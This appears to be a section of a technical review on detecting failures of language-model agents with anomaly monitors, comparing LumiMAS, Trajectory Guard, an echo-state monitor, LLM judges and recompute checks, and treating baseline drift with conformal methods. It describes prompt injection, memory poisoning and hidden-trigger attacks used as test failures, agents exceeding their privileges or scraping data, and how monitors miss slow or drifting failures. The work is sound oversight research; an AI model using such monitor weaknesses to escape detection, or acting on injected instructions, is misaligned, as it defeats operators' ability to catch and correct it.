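A monitor that raises no false alarms in 100 healthy test episodes could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, by the 3/n rule, so 100 episodes are too few to measure a low rate. Measuring a rate of 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 healthy episodes. Failures are usually scarcer than healthy episodes, which makes detection rates imprecise too. If a monitor detects 30 of 50 failures, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 46% to 72%.

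These intervals have to be based on variation between episodes, not between steps. Suppose 200 healthy episodes of 120 steps contain 240 false alarms, which is 1% of 24,000 steps. If the steps were independent, the 95% interval would be 0.87% to 1.13%. But if all the alarms came from 10 episodes with 24 alarms each, the interval based on variation between episodes would be 0.4% to 1.6%, nearly five times as wide. The 24,000 steps would then contain about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A bootstrap that redraws whole episodes gives such an interval without a formula. If the company ran the same month's invoices several times, the bootstrap should redraw whole months, because runs on the same invoices share the same difficulties.

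Averaging the delay over only the detected failures rewards a monitor for missing those that take longer to detect. Suppose monitor A detects 20 of 100 failures, each after 3 steps, and monitor B detects the same 20 after 3 steps and another 50 after 12. The average delay is 3 steps for A and 9.4 for B, even though B is at least as fast on every failure. It is better to report the share of all failures that each monitor detects within, for example, 5, 10 and 20 steps of the onset. Both detect 20% within 5 steps, but within 20 steps B detects 70% and A still only 20%. *TimeSeriesBench* offers a similar rule for time series, which credits a detection only if it comes within the first $k$ points of an anomaly. Alarms before the onset should be reported separately, since they may be luck.

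The company knows the onset of each injected failure and can produce as many as it likes, but it also chooses how visible they are, as Ettifouri and colleagues did with their synthetic loops. Natural failures aren't biased by that choice, but they often have no identifiable onset, as Naagarajan and Streif found. The company therefore needs to test on both and report the results separately, using injected failures to measure detection delay and natural ones to estimate the detection rate in use.

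The labels for natural failures should come from evidence that the monitor doesn't use. For one series in the UCR archive, Wu and Keogh used an electrocardiogram recorded at the same time to confirm a subtle anomaly in a patient's pulse. The company can likewise recompute the ledger from the original invoices, for a random sample of episodes as well as those that raised an alarm. If it checked only the flagged episodes, it would never find the failures that both monitors missed, and both detection rates would look too high.

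## What monitors of language-model agents have achieved

There are enough published numbers to judge three monitors of language-model agents: LumiMAS, Trajectory Guard and Dubey's echo-state monitor. All three learn normal behaviour from healthy runs, but they set their thresholds differently and count different things as failures. Their false-alarm rates per run range from 1% at best to 89% after an agent received a new tool.

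### LumiMAS

Solomon and colleagues tested LumiMAS on applications in which three to five agents cooperate, for example to plan a trip or write an Instagram post. They recorded more than 2,000 healthy runs of each application, and in the main experiments the agents ran on GPT-4o mini. The combined detector scores each run by its error in reconstructing the joined codes of two LSTM autoencoders. They chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a validation set of 200 runs, half of them failures. The test set has the same size and make-up.

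Most of the failures were deliberate attacks. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker puts malicious instructions into the user's input. Solomon and colleagues wrote three of these, which fed the agents false information, exhausted their resources or planted a hidden trigger. For indirect injection, they set up a web server whose pages led an agent from link to link. For memory poisoning, they put false entries into the database the agents consult. Hallucination and bias are harder to provoke, so they built two applications around question sets with known answers and checked the agents' answers against those.

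The last column of the table applies the base-rate formula to the case where one run in 1,000 fails.

| Failure | F1 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate per run | Precision at 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | 0.94 | 94% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Direct injection (three attacks) | 0.80 | 84% | 24% | 0.4% |
| Hallucination | 0.73 | 65% | 12% | 0.6% |
| Bias | 0.66 | 65% | 33% | 0.2% |
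| Memory poisoning | 0.54 | 61% | 65% | 0.09% |
| Average | 0.754 | 77% | 26.7% | 0.3% |

The average counts each direct injection separately. At the company with 10,000 episodes a day, the average rates would mean about 8 detected failures and 2,700 false alarms. The false-alarm rate is this high partly because of the threshold rule. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, choosing the threshold to maximize F1 on a half-anomalous set gave a false-alarm rate of 20%, which isn't far from LumiMAS's.

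Flagging every run in a balanced test set gives an F1 of 0.67. LumiMAS scored slightly lower on bias and much lower on memory poisoning, where it flagged healthy runs more often than poisoned ones. A threshold low enough to flag every run was available during tuning, so the chosen threshold must have worked better on the validation runs than on the test runs.

Much of the spread in results comes from how much each failure changes what is measured. An agent that follows links in circles uses far more time and tokens than usual, while poisoned memory changes only what the agents write. On memory poisoning, the autoencoder on execution measurements had a false-alarm rate of 75%, compared with 28% for the autoencoder on text embeddings. Averaged over all seven failures, the text autoencoder alone has an F1 of 0.77 and a false-alarm rate of 25%, slightly better than the combined detector. Solomon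 and colleagues call the combination the most stable of the three, which is hard to reconcile with its result on memory poisoning. Joining the raw measurements before compression, instead of the codes afterwards, raised F1 on memory poisoning to 0.75 but lowered it on hallucination and bias.

Results also varied between applications. On one that writes short stories, the combined detector caught 99% of attacks and raised one false alarm in 100 healthy runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5%. When the agents ran on another model, o3-mini, F1 for hallucination fell from 0.73 to 0.60. Solomon and colleagues suggest that this model's shorter exchanges gave the monitor less text to analyze.

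### Trajectory Guard

Advani's monitor checks an agent's plan (its list of intended steps) against the task. It is a Siamese network with one branch for the task and one for the plan. The plan branch is the recurrent autoencoder described earlier. Advani trained the monitor on 5,752 valid plans from two public collections, one of plain-language commands for businesses such as banks and telephone companies, and the other of structured tool calls.

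The main test set had 1,000 valid plans and 836 corrupted ones. Advani made the corrupted plans by having GPT-5 insert one to three steps that looked plausible but did not belong. In one example, a customer wants help with roaming charges and a new phone, and the corrupted plan also searches for applications to download. Advani set the threshold to maximise F1 on a validation set of valid plans and plans corrupted in the same way.

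The monitor detected 91% of corrupted plans, with a precision of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.92. Advani doesn't report a false-alarm rate, but the numbers of valid and corrupted plans imply a rate of about 5% per plan overall, with 10% on the plain-language plans and 4% on the tool calls. If one plan in 1,000 were bad, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real.

This is a much better false-alarm rate than LumiMAS achieved, but the test may have been easier. GPT-5 made both the validation failures and the test failures, so the threshold suits its way of corrupting plans. Insertion also makes a plan longer (the telephone example grew from four steps to six), so a rule that only counted steps might have caught some of these failures. Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity. The lightweight competitors were also weak. Two of them, a one-class support vector machine and an isolation forest, had F1 scores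 of 0.55 and 0.53, lower than the score of about 0.63 that flagging every plan would have achieved.

Advani also tried the monitor on two outside collections of failures. It flagged 86% of 3,802 runs from a security benchmark called RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither test included any healthy runs. Without healthy runs from the same agents, we can't tell whether the monitor flagged these runs because they failed or because they came from unfamiliar agents and looked unlike the training data.

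The monitor scores a plan in 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while the fastest language-model judge in the comparison took 557. On an ordinary processor the monitor takes 161 milliseconds, which makes it only about 3.5 times as fast as that judge. Its F1 score falls from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more.

### The echo-state monitor

Dubey's single-author preprint of August 2026 has the most detailed results of the three. It covers 2,823 episodes in 25 data sets, including 770 episodes in which live agents used real tools. The agents ran on small open models from the Qwen and Llama families and on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

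Setting up the monitor requires only healthy episodes. Its threshold is the 95% quantile of the highest CUSUM value in each healthy validation episode, so the intended false-alarm rate is 5% per episode. Collecting the telemetry and computing the score together take less than a millisecond per step.

To get failures with a known onset, Dubey injected them into running episodes. Detection rates on nine data sets depended heavily on the kind of failure:

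| Injected failure | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors that set off further errors | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% on seven data sets |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% on four of the five data sets that include it |
| Malformed tool results | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor detected 74% of behavioural failures, in which the agent starts to act differently, but only 27% of content failures, in which the agent's information is wrong. Dubey therefore added nine measurements of content, such as how little a tool result resembles the query. With a separate alarm for these, the detection rate rose to 58% for content failures and 79% for behavioural failures. Some of this gain may come just from giving the monitor a second way to raise an alarm. When the old and new measurements shared one false-alarm budget, detection of content failures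 rose only to 45%, and detection of behavioural failures fell to 73%.

Leaving out the token uncertainties changed AUROC by less than 0.001, which helps operators because many providers don't reveal token probabilities. The monitor also worked on Gemini, with an AUROC of 0.79. It detected 38% of Gemini failures and 57% of failures in a Qwen data set with the same tasks. The Gemini failures were shorter, with a median of 4 steps after onset, compared with 8 for Qwen. Among failures of similar length, the rates were close, at 53% and 56%.

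As described earlier, the forecaster's memory helps mainly when a failure lasts many steps. Averaged over whole data sets, the echo-state monitor and the memoryless Mahalanobis distance rank episodes about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.81. Dubey trained a combination of the two on labelled failures. It averaged 0.83, because its worst result on any data set was better than the worst result of either method alone. If an operator knows which of the two suits the agent, using that one alone usually works at least as well as the combination.

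Dubey then applied the method to two public benchmarks. The first, AFTraj-2K, has 1,111 healthy and 771 failed runs. The monitor's AUROC was 0.745, but when limited to a 5% false-alarm rate it detected only 4.8% of failures, no better than random alarms. Most failed runs ended within three steps of the failure's onset, and the monitor detected none of these. Among the few with nine or more steps left after onset, it detected 51%, compared with 17% for the Mahalanobis distance.

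The second benchmark, ATBench, labels runs as safe or unsafe. The monitor detected 31% of the unsafe runs. It detected about half of those in which the agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

### A new model or a new tool

Dubey tested whether a baseline carries over from one model to another by calibrating the monitor on agents running Qwen 2.5 7B and applying it to agents running Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and injected failures. AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and 75% of healthy episodes triggered an alarm. After recalibration on healthy Llama episodes, AUROC rose to 0.885. The monitor could therefore detect the Llama failures, and the Qwen baseline had caused the poor result.

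Moving the monitor to a smaller Qwen model also reduced its performance to chance. This result is harder to interpret because recalibration raised AUROC to only 0.556. The smaller model's failures may just be hard to detect.

A smaller change can have the same effect. LumiMAS's false-alarm rate rose from 25% to 89% when Solomon and colleagues gave the agents in their trip planner a weather tool. Its detection rate also rose, from 95% to 100%, because it now flagged nearly every run. Rewording one agent's description without changing its meaning raised the false-alarm rate only to 27%. These results make Trajectory Guard's high detection rates on failures collected by other researchers less convincing, since a monitor can detect almost every failure in unfamiliar data by flagging almost every run.

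### Failures that nobody injected

Dubey tested the monitor on natural failures by running 30 episodes at a temperature of 0.9 instead of the agents' usual 0.2. A higher temperature makes a model pick its next token more randomly. Eleven episodes failed. The agent stopped without answering in seven of them, made up a count in three, and mixed its sources with unsupported claims in one.

With its old calibration, the monitor caught one of the three made-up counts. Its AUROC on these episodes was between 0.31 and 0.42, so failures tended to score lower than successes. The seven episodes that stopped early may explain this, because they gave the CUSUM less time to grow. A five-line program that checked whether the last step was empty or a bare tool call caught all seven, with no false alarms.

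After recalibration on healthy episodes at the same temperature, the false-alarm rate was still 36%. Dubey attributes this to the high temperature, but that can't be the whole explanation. More varied behaviour in the calibration episodes should also raise the threshold, so the monitor would make fewer detections but its false-alarm rate would stay near the 5% target. A rate this far above the target suggests that the threshold was set using too few healthy episodes, or that these differed from the ones the monitor later scored.

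Dubey planned a larger study of made-up figures and committed to an analysis plan before collecting data. The plan required at least 10 hallucinations, but the 55 episodes produced only 2, so Dubey makes no claim about detection. Because so few failures occurred naturally, the evidence for the monitor comes almost entirely from injected ones.

### Judges and trained verifiers

The obvious alternative is to have another language model read the run. Solomon and colleagues tried two such judges on the same test sets. Their main comparison uses GPT-4o, but the cheaper GPT-4o mini did better. It detected 84% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 36%, and its average F1 of 0.755 is within 0.001 of LumiMAS's. LumiMAS detected fewer failures but raised fewer false alarms. It was also much faster, taking 0.06 seconds per decision where a judge took 8 or more. In Advani's comparison, the best judge,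 Gemini Flash 1.5, had an F1 of 0.95 against the monitor's 0.92.

Dubey tested a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge on 161 prompts from labelled episodes. It detected 55% of failures (95% confidence interval 44% to 65%) and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases (2% to 13%). The judge and the monitor missed different failures. The judge caught all 21 changes of goal but only 18% of the cases where the agent's context had been corrupted. The monitor caught all the corrupted-context cases in the same data set.

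This suggests combining the two, using the monitor to select which steps the judge reads. In Dubey's simulations, this arrangement made 8% as many calls as a judge that reads every step and kept 82% of its detections. Those figures assumed a judge that detects 90% of failures and has a 2% false-alarm rate. With the measured rates instead, the arrangement made 6% as many calls but kept only 43% of the detections. The judges in all these studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger model may well make fewer mistakes, at a higher price per call.

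An operator who has records of failed runs can also train a verifier on them. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created failed runs by taking successful agent runs, introducing an error at one step of each and having a language model continue from there. They combined the resulting 31,742 failed runs with the same number of successful ones. A model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on most of this data, reached a precision of 83% and a detection rate of 82% on the rest. If both figures refer to the failed runs, they imply a false-alarm rate of about 17%. Without fine-tuning, the same model had a detection rate of 69%.

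The verifier also identified the step where the error began and described the error acceptably in 54% of cases, while none of the untrained models reached 10%.

Liu and colleagues then left physical chores, such as cleaning a plate, out of the training data. The verifier detected failures on these tasks almost as well as a version trained on them. This compares well with Dubey's monitor, whose performance collapsed on a new model. However, the same procedure had created the failures in every domain, so the verifier may partly have learned to recognise the procedure's edits. Testing it on natural failures would settle the question, but this test contained none.

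### Checks that recompute the answer

Some failures can be detected without a model. Dubey's agents had to compute totals from the results of tool calls, and an ordinary program can compute them too. Dubey wrote three checks that need no baseline or threshold. The first recomputes the stated total from the tool results the agent received, the second confirms that the agent made every call the task requires, and the third tests whether each tool result has a form that the tool can return.

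Dubey ran the first two checks and the monitor on the same episodes:

| Temperature | Method | Failures detected | False alarms on healthy episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Echo-state monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| 0.2 | Check of totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| 0.2 | Check of totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| 0.9 | Echo-state monitor | 40% | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| 0.9 | Check of totals | 65% | 0 of 38 |
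| 0.9 | Check of totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 38 |

The monitor's false-alarm rate of 17% is more than three times its budget of 5%, and with 63 healthy episodes the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. In simulated telemetry, the same monitor stayed within its budget, with a rate of 4.4%. Almost half the episodes in the test that produced the 17% rate were failures, so most of the monitor's alarms were still correct. If only one episode in 1,000 were a failure, about 0.3% of its alarms would be correct, the same as for LumiMAS.

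The comparison at a temperature of 0.2 is biased towards the checks, because Dubey wrote them after inspecting the same failures. Dubey therefore left the checks unchanged and collected another 120 episodes with new tasks. The check of totals detected 54% of failures in these episodes, and together with the check of required calls it detected 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy episodes. The decline is small, about what one would expect from a fair test. On the same tasks with Llama agents, the unchanged checks caught all 110 failures with no false alarms, though only 10 episodes were healthy.

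A monitor that raises no false alarms in 64 episodes could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 4.6%. The check of tool results raised none in 1,825 healthy episodes, which puts the upper limit at about 0.16%. No other measurement in these studies comes near the 0.08% that the company in the invoice example needed for half of its alarms to be real. However, the check detects less, catching 46% of corrupted contexts and 44% of loops, nearly always within a step of the onset, and none of the other injected failures.

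In the invoice episode, the check of totals might miss the failure, because the agent's sums could match the invoices it did receive. A check for one file read per ledger entry would catch it, but only someone who knows the task well can write that rule. For an agent that drafts legal letters or answers open questions, there may be no total to recompute and no fixed list of calls. The main remaining advantage of a residual-based monitor over these checks is that it doesn't require such knowledge of the task.

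A low false-alarm rate also makes it safer to let an alarm trigger a repair. When a check failed, Dubey rolled the agent back to the last step at which it had gathered facts, told it which check had failed and let it continue. This repaired 45% of the failed episodes, compared with 16% when the agent tried again from the same point. Telling the agent what the check had found, often including the correct total, did no better. The success rate rose from 52% to 73%, and because the checks hadn't flagged any correct runs, the repairs spoiled none. The monitor would have sent 17% of correct runs back for repair.

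### Google's layered detector

Large providers have begun to offer such monitors as products. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection was in private preview in September 2026, open to customers who applied. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers. Lightweight statistical and machine-learning models first scan all traffic for unusual sessions. A language model then evaluates those sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. The third layer examines individual tool calls and their parameters in cases that need a closer look.

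The analysis runs outside the agent's loop, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop the step it is analysing. An application can retrieve the findings and block later tool calls. The product is offered alongside an older one, Agent Threat Detection, which looks for known malicious activity such as connections to bad addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. The two products correspond to anomaly detection and signature detection, which Axelsson distinguished for computer networks.

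Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives an example in which a user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has read out the whole catalogue. The session produces no error and does not explicitly breach any policy. The system's first layer flags the session for its volume and repetition, and the second classifies the activity as scraping. The system rates the finding as critical, with a probability of 95%, and its recommended actions include blocking the tool for that user.

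Neither Google Cloud nor Help Net Security gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The 95% is the system's own estimate for one session, and it would be informative only if about 95% of the findings given that estimate were real. An employee taking inventory could make the same sequence of calls as a scraper.

The closest published evidence on a layered design comes from Solomon and colleagues, who had a language model review the runs that LumiMAS flagged. Averaged over the seven failures, the review lowered the combined detector's false-alarm rate from 28% to 10% and its detection rate from 76% to 68%. The review took about 10 seconds per flagged run.

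The same reviewer upheld more than a third of the monitor's false alarms, and more than four-fifths in the bias application. On a separate sample of runs, it wrongly flagged only 5% of healthy ones. If its errors had been independent of the monitor's, the two layers together would have had a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%. A language model apparently often flags the same healthy runs as an autoencoder, so an operator has to measure the two layers' false-alarm rate together instead of multiplying their separate rates.

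Google says it is working on letting customers write their own detectors in plain language and test them on past traffic. A customer with a hand-checked sample of past sessions could then measure its detector's false-alarm rate on its own agent.

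## When the healthy baseline drifts

Using a threshold set on last month's healthy episodes assumes that this month's follow the same distribution. This seldom holds for long with a deployed agent, because its healthy behaviour changes. The drift can overwhelm an operator with false alarms. A monitor that adapts to the drift avoids most of them, but it may also adapt to a failure.

### What moves the baseline

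The most obvious cause of drift is a new model version. Dubey's monitor, calibrated on one model family, did little better than chance on another. The baseline can also shift when operators change the sampling temperature, reword prompts or add tools, when users bring new kinds of task, or when an agent with a memory learns something. Xie adds changes in refusal policy and user feedback.

A model rented through an API (an interface for sending it requests) can change without the operator's knowledge, because the operator doesn't control what runs behind the API. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantization, a new system prompt and further reinforcement learning among the possible modifications. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model endpoints from 10 providers over more than four months, which found 37 suspected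 changes at 29 endpoints. If all of these were real and the checks missed none, an endpoint changes about once every 20 months on average. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, where users might expect more stability. The providers Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

### Three hundred steps of drift

Suppose a monitor plots one standardized score per step and raises an alarm outside fixed limits of ±3 standard deviations. The agent stays healthy, but its mean score rises by 0.01 standard deviations per step, perhaps because users' requests are getting longer. With $Z$ a standard normal variable, the false-alarm rate after $t$ steps is

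$$\Pr(|Z + 0.01\,t| > 3)$$

The last column of the table shows the results when the monitor instead measures each score from a rolling baseline, the mean of the previous 200 steps. Both cases use the original standard deviation.

| Steps since the drift began | Healthy mean, in standard deviations | False-alarm rate per step, fixed baseline | False-alarm rate per step, rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
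| 0 | 0 | 1 in 370 | 1 in 360 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 80 |
| 200 | 2 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 43 |
| 300 | 3 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 43 |
| 1,000 | 10 | every step | 1 in 43 |

Fixed limits produce about 40 false alarms on average in the first 300 steps, compared with 0.8 without drift. The scores in the rolling baseline's window are 100.5 steps old on average, so the baseline lags the current mean by one standard deviation. Its false-alarm rate therefore settles at about eight times the original rate, however far the mean drifts.

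If the monitor also estimates the standard deviation from the same window, the false-alarm rate falls to about 1 in 140. This happens because the drift spreads out the scores in the window, which raises the estimate from 1 to $\sqrt{1 + 2^2/12} \approx 1.15$ and widens the limits. The wider limits also make failures harder to detect. A window of 20 steps would lag by only 0.1 standard deviations, but limits estimated from so few scores are erratic and would give a false alarm about once in 115 steps even on stable, normally distributed data.

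A rolling baseline absorbs slow failures too. If a failure raises the score by 0.001 standard deviations per step, then after 3,000 steps the mean has moved by three standard deviations, and half of all steps fall outside the fixed limits. The rolling baseline lags by only 0.1 standard deviations, so its alarm rate is about 1 in 345 instead of 1 in 360, a difference no operator would notice.

### Scores cannot separate drift from failure

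Suppose the invoice agent's outputs become a third shorter. It may be running on a new model version that writes more concisely, or it may have started to skip invoices. If both explanations produce the same distribution of scores, every rule based on those scores raises an alarm equally often in both cases. More generally, let $P$ be the distribution of the whole score record under harmless drift and $Q$ its distribution under the failure. With $F$ the chance of an alarm under $P$ and $D$ the chance under $Q$,

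$$D - F \le \max_A |Q(A) - P(A)|$$

where $A$ ranges over everything that could happen in the record. The right-hand side depends on the telemetry and the score, so a cleverer threshold can't increase it.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites several proofs that, without labelled data, nobody can predict with certainty how far a model has degraded. Such prediction becomes feasible under specific assumptions, such as knowing which variables cause which. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested a monitor that uses no labels on models that classify rows of data. In a synthetic test, the harmful change rotated the boundary between two classes, and the harmless one slid the inputs along the boundary by a matching amount. The monitor raised no alarms on small slides but raised false alarms on larger ones. It also raised false alarms on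 a minority of harmless shifts in real data, which the paper considers the realistic limit for a monitor of this kind.

An operator therefore needs information from outside the scores. The easiest source to maintain is a change log that records when the model version, prompt, tools or temperature setting changed. A shift that begins minutes after a logged change was probably caused by it. The shift may still be harmful, since an update can, for example, make an agent skip invoices.

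An operator can check whether the model itself has changed by sending it the same questions at regular intervals, so that a change in the answers cannot come from the users. *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of text from different dates with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* requests only one token and its log-probability, which made hourly checks affordable. In a test with known changes, its method had an AUROC of 0.915, against 0.878 for the better of two alternatives, though the confidence intervals overlap. In the live study, the running mean and standard deviation covered 100 samples, or about four days, so this rolling baseline could also absorb gradual change.

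An operator with many similar agents can compare them with one another. Mathieu, von Sachs and colleagues (2020) do this for sunspot observatories in *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data*. Solar activity affects every observatory's count, so they divide each count by the network's median. For anomaly scores, subtracting the median would serve the same purpose. If an update raises the scores of 50 agents by 2 and one agent's score by 5, that agent's score rises 3 more than the others'. The method needs most of the agents to be healthy, and subtracting the median hides an update that breaks every agent in the same way.

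Labelled samples are the most direct evidence of harm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as an excessive rise in a model's average loss above its level under nominal conditions. Suppose that after every suspicious shift the invoice company checks 300 random episodes by hand and investigates further if it finds at least two failures. It will investigate further 4% of the time if the failure rate has stayed at 0.1%, and 80% of the time if the rate has risen to 1%. Detecting smaller increases requires many more checks. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with estimated ones and calibrates the threshold to allow for bad estimates. This method controlled false alarms in experiments on real data, but an error estimator trained on the old model could go out of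 date after an update.

### Recalibrating on a schedule

The simplest remedy is to collect new healthy episodes and use them to reset the threshold. The conformal guarantee then holds for as long as later episodes remain exchangeable with the new calibration set.

Discarding all earlier episodes and starting again works well when the baseline changes abruptly on a known date. A false-alarm rate of 1% then requires at least 99 new healthy episodes. A company with 10,000 episodes a day collects these within 15 minutes, but a small firm with 20 a week waits five weeks and has no valid threshold in the meantime. Someone also has to confirm that the new episodes are healthy, or a failure that began with the change will become part of the baseline.

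Gradual drift has no single date from which to recalibrate, and the false-alarm rate climbs between recalibrations. In the worked example, even if the mean were reset to its exact current value every 100 steps, the rate would still rise from 1 in 370 to 1 in 44 before each reset, averaging about 1 in 118. Mathieu and colleagues rerun their calibration when they suspect the network has changed significantly. Between calibrations, they update the healthy mean and variance over a moving window, using only the most stable stations.

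### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, let the alarms themselves move the threshold. Their method produces a range that should contain the next observation, so for a monitor an observation outside the range is an alarm. The target alarm rate is $\alpha$. At each step the monitor uses a working level $\alpha_t$ and puts its threshold at the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of recent scores. It then updates the level:

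$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the step raised an alarm and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 5% and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, an alarm lowers the level by 0.00475, which raises the threshold. A quiet step raises the level by 0.00025, so it takes 19 quiet steps to offset one alarm.

The level can't run away. Below 0, the threshold is infinite, so there are no alarms and the level rises again. Above 1, every step raises an alarm and the level falls. Because the sum of all the updates stays bounded, so does the gap between the number of alarms and $\alpha T$:

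$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}$$

This holds for every possible sequence of data. The operator doesn't need to know anything about the shift, but must observe each step's outcome before the next step. A forecasting monitor does this, since the telemetry arrives anyway.

The guarantee covers only a long-run average. A rule that raises an alarm on every twentieth step, regardless of the scores, would also meet a target of 5%. In the example above, the bound is 191 divided by $T$, so it guarantees an average within one percentage point of the target only after 19,100 steps, or about 160 invoice episodes.

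Low targets cause a worse problem. With a target of 0.0084% per step and the same $\gamma$, a single alarm pushes the level so far below zero that the monitor can't raise another for roughly 11,700 steps. A step size of a tenth of the target avoids this, but the bound then guarantees an average alarm rate of at most twice the target only after 1.4 billion steps, more than three years of the company's traffic.

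The average alarm rate also includes correct alarms. If half of all steps start to fail, the method raises the threshold until only 5% of steps trigger an alarm, and so treats most of the failing steps as normal. An operator can prevent this by updating the threshold only on steps that someone has confirmed as healthy. The guarantee then applies to the false-alarm rate on those steps, but the method needs a steady supply of labels.

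Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of volatility for twelve stocks, with a target miss rate of 10%. They show four stocks on which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive level stayed near the target over two-year windows, and they report that it did well on all twelve stocks. It did much worse when they stopped dividing each error by the predicted volatility. A good score can therefore handle most of the drift before any adaptation begins.

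Another bound covers the error at a single step, assuming that a hidden state drives the drift. The best $\gamma$ depends on how fast the ideal level moves, which the operator rarely knows. If that level moves by 0.0001 per step, the bound allows a typical error of 12 percentage points even with the best $\gamma$ and ideal quantile estimates. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over short periods that require neither the hidden-state model nor the speed of the drift.

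Adaptation has a price when nothing drifts. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, add up over $T$ steps how far the chance of an alarm, given the data so far, lies from its target. For ordinary conformal prediction on independent, stable data the total grows like $\sqrt{T}$. Now require the long-run average to stay within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of the target on every possible sequence. The best possible total then grows like

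$$T^{\max(1/2,\;\beta)}$$

so the requirement costs nothing extra, in this rate, up to $\beta = 1/2$. Adaptive conformal inference with steps that shrink to match pays more, with a total of order $T^{(1+\beta)/2}$. At $\beta = 1/2$ and 10,000 steps, leaving out constants, that is 1,000 against 100. Gui and colleagues reach the better rate by running ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the average is about to break its limit.

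### Weighting the healthy episodes

If the operator knows how the tasks have changed, old calibration data can remain useful. Suppose 90 of 100 healthy calibration episodes were routine and 10 involved handwritten invoices, and now half of all episodes are handwritten. Each old episode receives a weight $w$ equal to the new share of its type divided by the old share, which is 0.56 for routine and 5 for handwritten. The weighted conformal p-value is

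$$p = \frac{w_{\text{new}} + \sum_{i:\,S_i \ge S_{\text{new}}} w_i}{w_{\text{new}} + \sum_i w_i}$$

If only four calibration episodes, all handwritten, score at least as high as a new handwritten episode, the unweighted $p$ is 5/101, or just under 5%, and the monitor raises an alarm. With weights, $p$ is 25/105, or 24%, and the monitor does not raise an alarm. Weighting reduces precision, because the reweighted set is worth only about 36 equally weighted episodes. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) uses the same idea for time series, setting the threshold at a weighted quantile of past scores.

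*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) feeds such p-values into a test martingale, the running bet against the healthy baseline described earlier, and keeps the martingale's bound on false alarms. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. When it detects a change, the method trains a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and derives the weights from the classifier's output. If the main martingale later raises an alarm too, the inputs have shifted too far for the weights to correct. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

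For an agent, the method could use tasks as inputs and telemetry as outcomes, so it would need no human labels. It would adapt to a new mix of users but raise an alarm when the agent handled the same tasks differently, even if the cause was a harmless model update.

The bound requires exact weights and an unchanged relation between inputs and outcomes. Estimated weights are never exact, and Prinster and colleagues leave robustness to approximate weights for future work. They also had to correct their theorem, because earlier versions of the paper omitted the condition that a new observation may depend on which values came before but not on their order. An agent's steps violate that condition too, but whole episodes can satisfy it if the agent keeps no memory between them.

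In an experiment on medical spending, Prinster and colleagues made a harmless change in the mix of patients. The unweighted martingale raised unnecessary alarms, but the weighted one did not. On images, the weighted version tolerated mild changes in brightness and raised an alarm on severe ones. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, the weighted martingale took 116 to 190 observations on average to respond, while a method that tracks the model's losses, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took 537 to 803. The advantage was smaller against a version of loss tracking that controls the average run length instead, and it disappeared on bicycle-hire data.

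### Agents that learn from one another

*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) tests fixed and rolling limits on agents whose healthy behaviour changes by design. Five agents running on GPT-4o mini share a pool of 50 questions, ten of which have answers that change from time to time. Each agent starts with a fifth of the answers in its memory and learns the rest by questioning the other agents. An agent's accuracy on the changing questions falls to about 20% unless its memory favours recent entries, so it has to keep updating its answers to perform well.

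At each time step, the monitor converts the agents' answers into embeddings and summarizes the distances between them as one number for the whole group. Fixed limits calculated from steps 100 to 300 soon produced repeated false alarms as the group kept learning. Rolling limits calculated from the last 200 steps mostly avoided them.

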